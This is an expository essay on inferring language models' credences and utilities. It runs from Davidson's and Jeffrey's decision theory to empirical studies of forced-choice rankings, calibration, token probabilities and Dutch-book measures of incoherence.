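In an atomless language, we can find an endless list of mutually incompatible sentences, such as "the letter arrives on day 1", "the letter arrives on day 2" and so on. If the language is also complete, then for every set of days it has a different sentence, which is true if the letter arrives on one of those days. We can number all the finite sentences of a language, but Georg Cantor proved that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers, so most of the required sentences don't exist.

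Jeffrey could avoid this problem because he didn't require a sentence for every proposition, but that solution wasn't available to Davidson, whose evidence consisted entirely of preferences among sentences.

One could reply that an approximation is good enough, especially if we already accept that interpretation leaves some things unsettled. A language with a sentence for each of ten coin tosses can divide any unrelated sentence into 1,024 equally likely parts. If the speaker doesn't care how the coin lands, comparing these parts could give a close estimate of the ratio between her credences in two equally desirable sentences. But this assumes that some credences and desirabilities fit her preferences. Showing this would require a version of Bolker's theorem that holds approximately for a rich enough language, and Rabinowicz says that proving one would not be trivial.

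The gap matters more because Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle recover belief, desire and meaning together, and without such a theorem he hadn't shown it. He described his theory as a conceptual exercise and did not think it explained how people understand each other in everyday life.

### Treating propositions like numbers

In *A measurement theoretic account of propositions* (2006), the philosopher Eli Dresner proposes an alternative that starts from the theory of measurement. We can use numbers to measure length because relations between numbers match relations between objects. If we lay two rods end to end, for example, the number for their combined length is the sum of the numbers for each rod. Dresner similarly treats propositions as abstract objects that we use to keep track of a speaker's sentences and attitudes. Implication between two propositions could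 then represent a relation between two of her sentences or beliefs.

In 2014 Dresner extended the approach to decision theory, which assigns numbers to the same attitudes that we describe with propositions, and asked how the numbers relate to the propositions. He judged that Davidson's unified theory had failed to explain this. His own account covers meaning, the content of thoughts, and action, and uses Savage's decision theory instead of Jeffrey's. That would avoid the indeterminacy of credences in Jeffrey's theory, but an interpreter would still need a way to find out which states and outcomes the speaker has in mind.

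## Ranking outcomes with language models and what the rankings reveal

Davidson left open how an interpreter would detect a speaker's preferences among sentences, but a researcher can ask a language model which sentences it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 sentences and 23 models, which makes their experiment the closest to Davidson's data. They used the answers to measure utilities but did not try to infer credences.

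### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The sentences ranged from "You receive a kayak" to one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two of them at a time as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with one letter. They usually ran each prompt ten times, put the options in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected which pairs to ask about, favoring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had come up less often.

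They then fitted a random utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one choice to the next. In the version they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of each outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should choose the first over the third about 98% of the time, which a researcher can check.

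The scale comes from how consistently the model chooses, whereas Ramsey's came from gambles, so the two can differ. Someone may take $11 over $10 every time while hardly caring about the extra dollar, but a scale based on consistency would put a large gap between the two sums. We therefore need separate evidence before treating the fitted means as strengths of desire.

### Transitivity, lotteries and capability

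Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing three outcomes at random and estimating how often the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. However, random triples from this list are an easy test, because few people would find it hard to choose between outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

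Their lottery tests provide separate evidence about whether the scale measures strength of desire. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery. If the scale does measure strength, each lottery's fitted utility should equal its expected utility. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models also had fewer cycles, and a single utility scale predicted their remaining choices better.

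These models dated from 2024 or earlier and answered with a single letter. Later work casts doubt on the trend. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and used a model to write three better and three worse versions of each by changing one relevant feature. They had the tested models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. As an outcome improves, a tested model should never choose it less often over the same statement. The table gives the percentage of seven-version sequences that met this condition.

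| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when they could reason before answering, but the middle-sized model did best with or without reasoning. The test is strict because a single small dip fails a whole sequence, but it is also lenient because an outcome that always wins or always loses passes. It also depends on the model that wrote the versions and the second model that checked them having been right about which were better.

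Models do much better when the improvement is stated as a number. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with outcomes in which the model saves some number of people or animals. The average correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998. A model can pass that test by comparing two numerals, so the result is weak evidence that its other preferences are consistent with one another.

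*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each, and found that a single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets passed when the model also had to make each choice at least 90% of the time. These high failure rates are not directly comparable to a cycle rate below 1%, because one inconsistency can fail an entire set and the researchers chose dilemmas that put principles in conflict.

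### Answers that depend on position

When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter even when the two outcomes swap places. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and they found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out choices much better.

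That is good evidence that an even split is the right number to use. It doesn't show that the model regards the outcomes as equally good, because a model that couldn't compare them might answer in the same way. We could distinguish indifference from an inability to compare by improving one option slightly. If the model is indifferent between a kayak and a horse, it should prefer a kayak and $100 to the horse. If it still answers "A" in both orders, indifference doesn't explain its answers.

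Another approach is to let the model answer without choosing an option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that two-option questions make responses very sensitive to framing, and adds the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide". The two added answers should be recorded separately, because Jeffrey's theory allows ties in the ranking but not unranked pairs.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured position effects directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk, and compared the probabilities of answering "A" and "B". Two of their measures have familiar names but unusual definitions:

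- Completeness is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, and the other models scored at least 0.9. A model that always answers "A" scores 1, so this measures whether it follows the format and not whether it can rank the options.
- Reflexivity is whether the model treats two copies of the same portfolio alike. The score is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", divided by their sum. If the model answers "A" 95% of the time and "B" 5% of the time, it scores 0.1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

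The reflexivity scores fit the indifference interpretation quite well, since the options were identical and either answer led to the same portfolio. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that every model chose the portfolio with both higher return and lower risk whenever there was one, and that cycles were rare in most models.

A different result is more damaging for anyone who wants to infer credences. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the odds between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The paper concludes that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't, and Jeffrey's method needs both.

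### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility over lotteries with known chances if its preferences meet four conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested each condition on a range of models.

For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and required the same choice. They tested transitivity with triples, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery paying either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch to the lottery once and not switch back. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference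 reversed.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often. But Tak and colleagues told the model to maximize its monetary gain in the continuity and independence prompts, so passing those tests shows that it can pursue that goal consistently, not that it has stable preferences of its own. They count an answer that changes with the order of the options as a failure of completeness, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifference. The stricter rule is reasonable here because the model could have answered "Indifferent".

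We could not infer a model's credences even from a perfect score, because the prompts state all the chances. In another of their experiments, Qwen3, a small reasoning model, strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one whose chance was not stated. If a model did this whichever side of the unknown gamble paid out, no probabilities would fit its choices, because it would need a credence below 0.5 in each of two events even though one or the other must happen.

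### Wording, context and real choices

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, changed the option labels and added unrelated software code, and the fitted utilities remained highly correlated. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead changed the task, asking models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

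An exchange rate is how much of one good the model treats as equal in value to a given amount of another. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change of the median size would turn that ten into about four or 25. A utility scale can therefore look stable under a correlation test even when the exchange rates people quote from it change a great deal.

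The form of the question matters too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models expressed different cultural preferences when they compared cover letters than when they rated them one at a time. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these answers, like the others, are only statements about preference, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has models choose between real tasks. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to get them to perform better.

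### What would turn the rankings into credences

None of this work yet gives us a model's credences. Jeffrey's method needs the model to rank combinations of sentences as well as the sentences themselves. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the desirabilities are 10 for A, 0 for B and 7 for "A or B". By the averaging rule,

[P(A) × 10 + P(B) × 0] / [P(A) + P(B)] = 7.

So 3 × P(A) = 7 × P(B), and P(A):P(B) = 7:3. The disjunction's utility is seven tenths of the way from B's to A's because the model assigns A a probability of 70%, given that one of them is true.

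To get the credences rather than only their ratio, we also need a negation and a tautology. Let A be "the vaccine trial succeeds" and B be "the trial fails", and suppose the trial may also be inconclusive. If the tautology has a desirability of 4.8 and "not A" has a desirability of 2, then P(A) = (4.8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.35. P(B) is then 0.15, and the credence in an inconclusive trial is 0.5. The first five rows of the table are now fixed, and the averaging rule predicts the last two.

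| Sentence | Desirability | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The trial succeeds (A) | 10 | Data |
| The trial fails (B) | 0 | Data |
| It succeeds or fails | 7 | Data |
| It succeeds or it doesn't | 4.8 | Data |
| It doesn't succeed | 2 | Data |
| It is inconclusive | 2.6 | Prediction |
| It doesn't fail | 5.65 | Prediction |

The calculation assumes that the desirabilities are known, but a ranking gives only their order. By Bolker's result, the same order also fits credences of about 0.53 in success, 0.08 in failure and 0.39 in an inconclusive trial, if the desirabilities are adjusted to match. The ratio of success to failure is then almost 7:1. Fitted utilities would select one scale, but only if we assume that how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another measures how strongly it prefers it.

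Lotteries with stated chances avoid that assumption. We could use another of Ramsey's imaginary gambles and ask whether the model would rather learn that the trial "succeeds or fails" or have a random device make it succeed with a 70% chance and fail with a 30% chance. If the model is indifferent and maximizes expected utility, the ratio of its credence in success to its credence in failure is 7:3, whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes.

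The implicit lotteries in *Utility Engineering* come nearest to this test. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average utility of individual candidates winning, and the two were closer in more capable models. "A Democrat wins" is in effect a disjunction of wins by individual candidates, so this is a form of the averaging rule. But to calculate the average they needed probabilities for the candidates, which are what Davidson wanted to find. We couldn't infer those probabilities from the utilities if there were more than two candidates, because one equation can't determine several ratios. We would also need the model to rank disjunctions of pairs of candidates.

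### Testing whether "or" follows the averaging rule

A search of preprints for this section found no study that had tested the averaging rule on a language model. Such a test would take little compute. Four mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, together with all their disjunctions, give 15 sentences and so 105 pairs for the model to choose between. If the model follows the rule, four desirabilities and three independent credences should explain all its choices. A researcher could fit these seven numbers to the choices on some pairs and test whether they predict the rest.

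The prompt should ask which sentence the model would rather learn is true, in both orders, with separate answers for "equal" and "cannot compare". Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions, since different roles needn't share the same beliefs. The following checks would show whether the model treats "or" as Jeffrey's theory requires:

- "A or B" meets Jeffrey's averaging condition by ranking between A and B.
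- "A or B", "B or A" and other equivalent sentences rank level.
- The ratios agree. If P(A):P(B) is 7:3 and P(B):P(C) is 3:10, then "A or C" must give 7:10.
- New evidence moves the disjunction. If the model reads that an earlier trial went well and the ratio rises to 9:1, "succeeds or fails" should rise from 7 to 9, while the values of success and failure stay the same.

A model that always placed "A or B" halfway between A and B would pass the first two checks and fail the fourth. A sensible starting point would be a case where the probabilities are known, such as a draw from 20 tickets, of which 7 lead to success, 3 to failure and 10 to an inconclusive result. If a model failed there, we would have little reason to trust the credences we inferred from its preferences about real trials.

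The choice of sentences also matters. "You receive a kayak or a horse" sounds like an offer to choose, and an agent who expects to choose will value it at least as highly as the better gift. The averaging rule would then wrongly imply that the better gift was certain. Asking which sentence the model would make true causes a similar problem. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) gives a theory of such choices, in which making a sentence true takes the agent to the closest situation where it holds. Suppose that two situations are equally likely. In the first, A is closer and worth 10, while B is worth 0. In the second, B is closer and worth 10, while A is worth 0. Making A true is worth 5 on average, and so is making B true, but making "A or B" true is worth 10.

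### Whether an interpreter who reads English needs Davidson's method

Davidson's interpreter had to find the speaker's word for "not both" before calculating anything. A researcher who prompts a model in English can skip that stage, because the model's ordinary use of "not" and "or" is strong evidence of what they mean in its output. The researcher can also ask for a probability directly. The rest of the method is still useful because it gives a second estimate of the credence, from answers that never mention probability. If a model's stated probability of success is 35% but its preferences imply 60%, at least one of the two figures is a poor measure of its credence.

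Understanding two English sentences also doesn't tell us what a model's choice between them expresses. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money, considered which answer the user expected, and leaned toward "Indifferent" before answering $30. That answer may reflect a guess about the expected response rather than a preference for money. Davidson's method can't rule this out, since a model could guess consistently. But the method makes consistent guessing harder, because it is far from obvious which response is expected when the options are "the trial is inconclusive" and "the trial doesn't succeed."

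The model might fail the test because it misunderstands "or", or because it understands the word but still reacts to how a sentence describes things, as people do. Bjorndahl and Halpern compare requiring that every citizen earn at least $15 an hour with requiring every business owner to pay at least that much. Their theory lets an agent rank these differently even if an observer can see that they are equivalent. If the model is reacting to descriptions, an interpreter could keep the ordinary translation of "or" and give up the assumption that equivalent sentences are equally desirable. Jeffrey's formulas would then no longer yield a single credence for a proposition that two equivalent sentences express.

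## Whether next-token probabilities are credences

A language model's next-token probabilities concern which word comes next in a text, not whether a proposition is true, so we can't read its credences directly off them. This is so even though the model produces these probabilities every time it runs, while inferring a credence from a ranking of sentences takes many questions and a lot of calculation. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that gives "green" a high probability after "The banana is" may have learned something about how people write, so we can't conclude that it has a high credence that most bananas are green.

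### From answers to a credence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to close this gap by giving the model the text "Is it the case that p?", where p is a proposition, and looking up the probability that the next token is "yes". This connects a token probability to a whole proposition, and it works for any proposition we can put into words.

The resulting number is too low, because a model can also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of every answer that expresses assent. They could have told the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but that would change the text it is continuing. The total is still too low if the model sometimes avoids the question, for example by saying that an AI can't address such issues. Their final definition leaves out evasions and compares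 assent only with dissent:

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.50, agrees using different words with probability 0.10, says "no" with probability 0.20, and evades the question with probability 0.20.

| Version | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All assent | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Assent as a share of assent and dissent | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) | 0.75 |
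| "Yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) | 0.71 |

The last row is a shortcut for researchers who don't want to list every form of assent. How close it comes to the full ratio depends on the model.

Hofweber and colleagues don't count "I am sure that p" as assent, although it plainly expresses agreement. They want to test whether a model that says it is sure has a high credence, and the test would be partly circular if those answers helped determine the credence. They also don't require the credences in p and "not p" to add up to 1. The two numbers come from separate questions, and if they don't add up to 1, the model's credences break a rule of rationality.

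The definition assumes that the model's answers are sincere. If a model has learned to deny something it believes, the ratio will give it a low credence in that proposition, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method doesn't apply to such a model. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether models connect assertion with belief. In the study, 12 models were asked about a speaker called Robin who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models mostly judged this odd, and accepted it much more often when Robin was reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. So they seem to know that people normally believe what they assert, but this doesn't show that the models normally believe what they assert themselves.

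### Which models could have beliefs

The ratio measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining has none, even if its internal states represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who isn't a head chef can imagine being one without making a mistake. Pretraining shapes a model's internal states to predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped the model predict its training text, that picture wouldn't be defective by the standard of pretraining, so it wouldn't be a belief.

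Later training can introduce a different standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favors internal states that lead to the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states may be beliefs. The same could happen if developers connect the model to a camera or choose its training text for accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they believe is true, and leave open how close the connection to truth has to be.

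This argument makes belief depend on why a model has its weights. Two models could have identical weights even though one learned from text that happened to be true and the other learned from the same text after someone had selected it for being true. The argument implies that only the second could have beliefs, although both would answer every question the same way. An interpretationist who attributes beliefs based on behavior would have to treat the two models the same.

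### Objections to the ratio

Keeling and Street consider the same three steps, from "yes" alone to the ratio, and reject all of them. They agree that we can ignore a token such as "triangle", which has no bearing on the question. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" express attitudes toward the proposition, and the ratio leaves them out too.

Ignoring answers other than "yes" and "no" can make a large difference. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.06, "no" with probability 0.02 and "unlikely" with probability 0.92. The ratio is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, so we would call the model fairly confident of something that it nearly always describes as unlikely. But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include hedged answers, such as by combining a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because the word "probably" and its token probability each express a degree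 of confidence. If we counted "probably" as 0.7 of a "yes", we would have to choose the 0.7 ourselves. Keeling and Street also object that the probabilities change when we ask the same question in different words, a problem that affects most of the other methods too.

Software settings can also distort estimates of a model's probabilities. Suppose we estimate the probability of "yes" by asking the question many times. One common setting, top-p sampling, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. If "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, the model will output "yes" every time, and we will estimate its probability as 1.

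Temperature has a similar effect. The network first gives each token k a score x_k, called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all tokens. The odds between any two tokens are therefore the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers and have odds of 3:1, the probability of "yes" is 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9:1 and the probability rises to 0.90. The user hasn't given the model any evidence by changing the setting, so it is hard to see why its credence should have changed.

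Keeling and Street suggest the reply that we could treat a temperature of 1 as the correct setting and sample from all the tokens, because developers usually train models at that temperature and training corrects the resulting probabilities against real text. They accept that this would remove the distortion, but point out that we would still lack a reason to think the undistorted probabilities express credences.

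### The probability of saying "yes"

At the standard settings, the ratio measures how often the model would say "yes" if we asked repeatedly and counted only the answers that assent or dissent. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove a general version of this, which also covers models that write some text before answering. For those models, we have to average over many runs. Suppose a model reasons its way to "yes" in half of its runs and to "no" in the other half, and is almost certain to give the corresponding answer once it has finished reasoning. Each run alone suggests near certainty, but the average is 0.5. Sun and Zhang call the answer probabilities in a single run "model belief", but take no position on whether models really have beliefs.

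How often a language model says "yes" may reflect a choice. Buchanan and Foster show that the temperature formula is exactly a random utility model, the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted to choices between outcomes. The logits serve as the utilities, and the temperature sets how much they vary at random. On this reading, saying "yes" is an act like accepting a bet, and its probability depends on both the language model's credence and what it gains by being right.

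Consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its credence in p is c, the expected reward is c for "yes" and 1 − c for "no". Let s be its sensitivity, meaning how strongly it responds to a difference in expected reward. Then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(2c − 1))).

With a credence of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 20, the exponent is −4 and the agent says "yes" about 98% of the time. The table compares this agent with four others.

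| Credence | Sensitivity | Penalty for a wrong "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | None | 98% |
| 0.9 | 5 | None | 98% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2 | None | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2 | None | 83% |

The agents in the first two rows have very different credences but answer alike. In the third row, an agent that thinks p more likely than not almost always answers "no" because it faces a penalty for wrongly saying "yes". In the fourth row, the probability of "yes" happens to match the agent's credence, but in the fifth, a more confident agent with the same sensitivity has a credence that differs from its probability of "yes". As with the refused bet, we can't separate credence from the other influences on the choice using a single probability of "yes".

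Wagner and Abend expect a model that tries to answer correctly to behave like the agent in the first row, because an agent with an accurate credence of 0.6 would be right 60% of the time if it always said "yes", but only 52% of the time if it said "yes" in 60% of cases. They conclude that researchers who compare a model's token probabilities with its accuracy and call it overconfident are making a category error. They recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, since its credence is then the accurate answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate too.

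Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) illustrate the difference in *Certain but not Probable?*. When they told GPT-4.1 to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result, "heads" had an average token probability of 0.999. When they told it to roll a fair die, it said "4" every time, with an average probability of 0.92. It would be strange to infer that GPT-4.1 is almost sure a fair coin will land heads. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that these prompts ask the model to produce a result, whereas theirs asks whether something is true. This is a good defense against the coin example, but a model that has learned to give its best guess would also tend to concentrate probability on one answer to a yes-or-no question.

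### How training affects the probabilities

Whether a token probability resembles a credence or a choice depends partly on how the developers trained the model. Let q be the model's probability of "yes", and suppose "yes" is the right continuation in a fraction c of similar cases. Pretraining penalizes the model by −ln q when the text continues with "yes" and by −ln(1 − q) when it continues with "no". The average penalty is therefore

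−c ln q − (1 − c) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals c. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, usually scores the answer the model gives. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is cq + (1 − c)(1 − q). Whenever c is above 0.5, this is highest when q is 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. In practice developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so q doesn't usually go all the way to 1.

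A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that pretrained models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that later training makes their calibration much worse. That early work dealt mainly with questions that a single token can answer, such as multiple-choice questions.

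Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the result to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on models from four families, base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion weights. Models trained further were often overconfident. In one family, a version trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that also learned from preferences between answers did not.

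They explain the good calibration of base models with a simple argument. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. It could then reduce its training penalty by making its favorite answer a little less likely in all those cases, and long training should find such an easy improvement. To make this change, the model needs some information, before it starts writing, about how likely it is to give each answer. This requirement may explain why calibration also broke down when base models reasoned step by step through math problems, where they can't predict their answer in advance. Those models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it was only a little more common than the others.

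Probabilities grouped by meaning do track whether answers are true, which helps answer Keeling and Street's complaint that token probabilities don't apply to propositions. But calibration is weak evidence of credence. A model that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on a list that was half true and half false. A model could also be calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person. Hofweber and colleagues deny that base models have beliefs. On their view, the models whose probabilities best match the truth have no credences, and training with rewards has distorted the probabilities of the models that may have them.

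Other features of later training may add to the distortion. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. It also reports that chat models are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The probability they give a proposition therefore depends partly on who appears to have stated it.

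### Whether the probabilities predict what a model does

If token probabilities express credences, they should help explain what a model does in other situations. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the token probability of each answer it chose. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, which it was told to choose if none of the others was clearly correct.

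The original probabilities were much too high. Kumaran and colleagues calibrated them by recomputing them at a temperature of 4.1, which they chose using a separate set of 1,000 questions. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.57 if the other three options share the rest equally. This is a difficulty for the view that a model's credences are its probabilities at a temperature of 1, because GPT-4o would then be wildly overconfident. The adjusted probabilities aren't clearly its credences either, since the researchers used the correct answers to choose the temperature.

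Still, the adjusted probabilities predicted GPT-4o's behavior well. Raising the probability by 0.1 reduced the chance that GPT-4o would decline to answer by about 12 percentage points. This effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty or any other factor tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When its adjusted confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it should have answered every time, but it answered only half the time. The choices alone don't show whether the adjusted figure overstates the model's confidence or the model is more cautious than its instructions require.

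For a causal test, they used Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model whose internal activity they could change. They measured the difference in its activity between questions where it strongly favored an answer over declining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. Shifting the activity toward low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of the time, and shifting it toward high confidence reduced the rate to 7.0%.

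This resembles the test a mentalist would use to decide whether an internal quantity is a credence. But the researchers defined confidence partly by how low the token probability of declining was, so they may have changed the model's willingness to answer without changing its credence in the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but that token probability is very close to the behavior they wanted to explain. The full test would also look for effects on bets and forecasts, where the model can't decline.

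Kumaran and colleagues also asked all four models they analyzed to rate separately how likely their chosen answer was to be right. These ratings predicted which questions a model would decline even after taking the token probabilities into account, although they were worse than the token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activity just before the answer predicted both measures, and once that activity was known, neither measure added much to a prediction of the other. If Gemma has a credence in its answer, the token probability is probably only a partial measure of it.

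## Measuring incoherent probabilities and finding the nearest coherent ones

We can't tell from one stated probability whether a model has the corresponding credence. But we can check whether its answers to several related questions are coherent without knowing the truth or the model's utilities. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6, its answers are incoherent, because no probability function could produce both. Researchers can measure how far such answers are from coherent ones. The calculation also finds coherent probabilities close to the model's answers, which an interpreter might hope to treat as its credences.

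### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that no one can make a Dutch book against probabilities for a finite set of events if and only if they are coherent, meaning that at least one probability function fits them all. Ramsey had already remarked that anyone who breaks the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence. They treat each probability a model states as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader can buy or sell any fraction of a ticket at that price. Let p_i be the price for event i, and let b_i be the number of tickets the trader buys, which is negative for a sale. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's profit in outcome j is then

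Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i), summed over all the events.

The trader chooses the b_i to maximize the lowest of these profits. The tickets bought and sold can add up to no more than 1, since otherwise the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The highest guaranteed profit is 0 if the probabilities are coherent and positive if they aren't.

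In one of their cases, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the whole. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The trader collects a third and pays out a third if the return falls in either part, and no ticket pays otherwise, so the trader makes about 0.011 in every case.

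### Why the profit is also a distance

If "nearest" means that the largest change to any one probability is as small as possible, the nearest coherent probabilities in this case are about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. Each differs from the model's answer by about 0.011, the same as the profit.

To see why the two numbers match, suppose the true chances were q, where q is any coherent set of probabilities. The trader's average profit would be Σ b_i (q_i − p_i). Since the tickets add up to at most 1, this average can't exceed the largest difference between q and the model's answers. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so no Dutch book can earn more than the largest change needed to reach q. In the example, a bet earns 0.011 and a coherent set is 0.011 away, so there can't be a better bet or a nearer set. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the best bet's guaranteed profit always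 equals the distance to the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

An interpreter can therefore use the profit to work out how much at least one of the model's answers has to change. However, the profit covers only the events in the test. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so a model that scores 0 on 14 questions may give a fifteenth answer that is incoherent with the others. We also cannot test every event at once, because even 30 unrelated events allow more than a billion combinations of outcomes. Dragonevskiy cites proofs that checking coherence is NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast for every large set of claims.

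### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date in the second half of 2025. They gave each model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the certain event and the impossible one. The models answered each question in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. They collected 365,100 answers, most of them from GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights.

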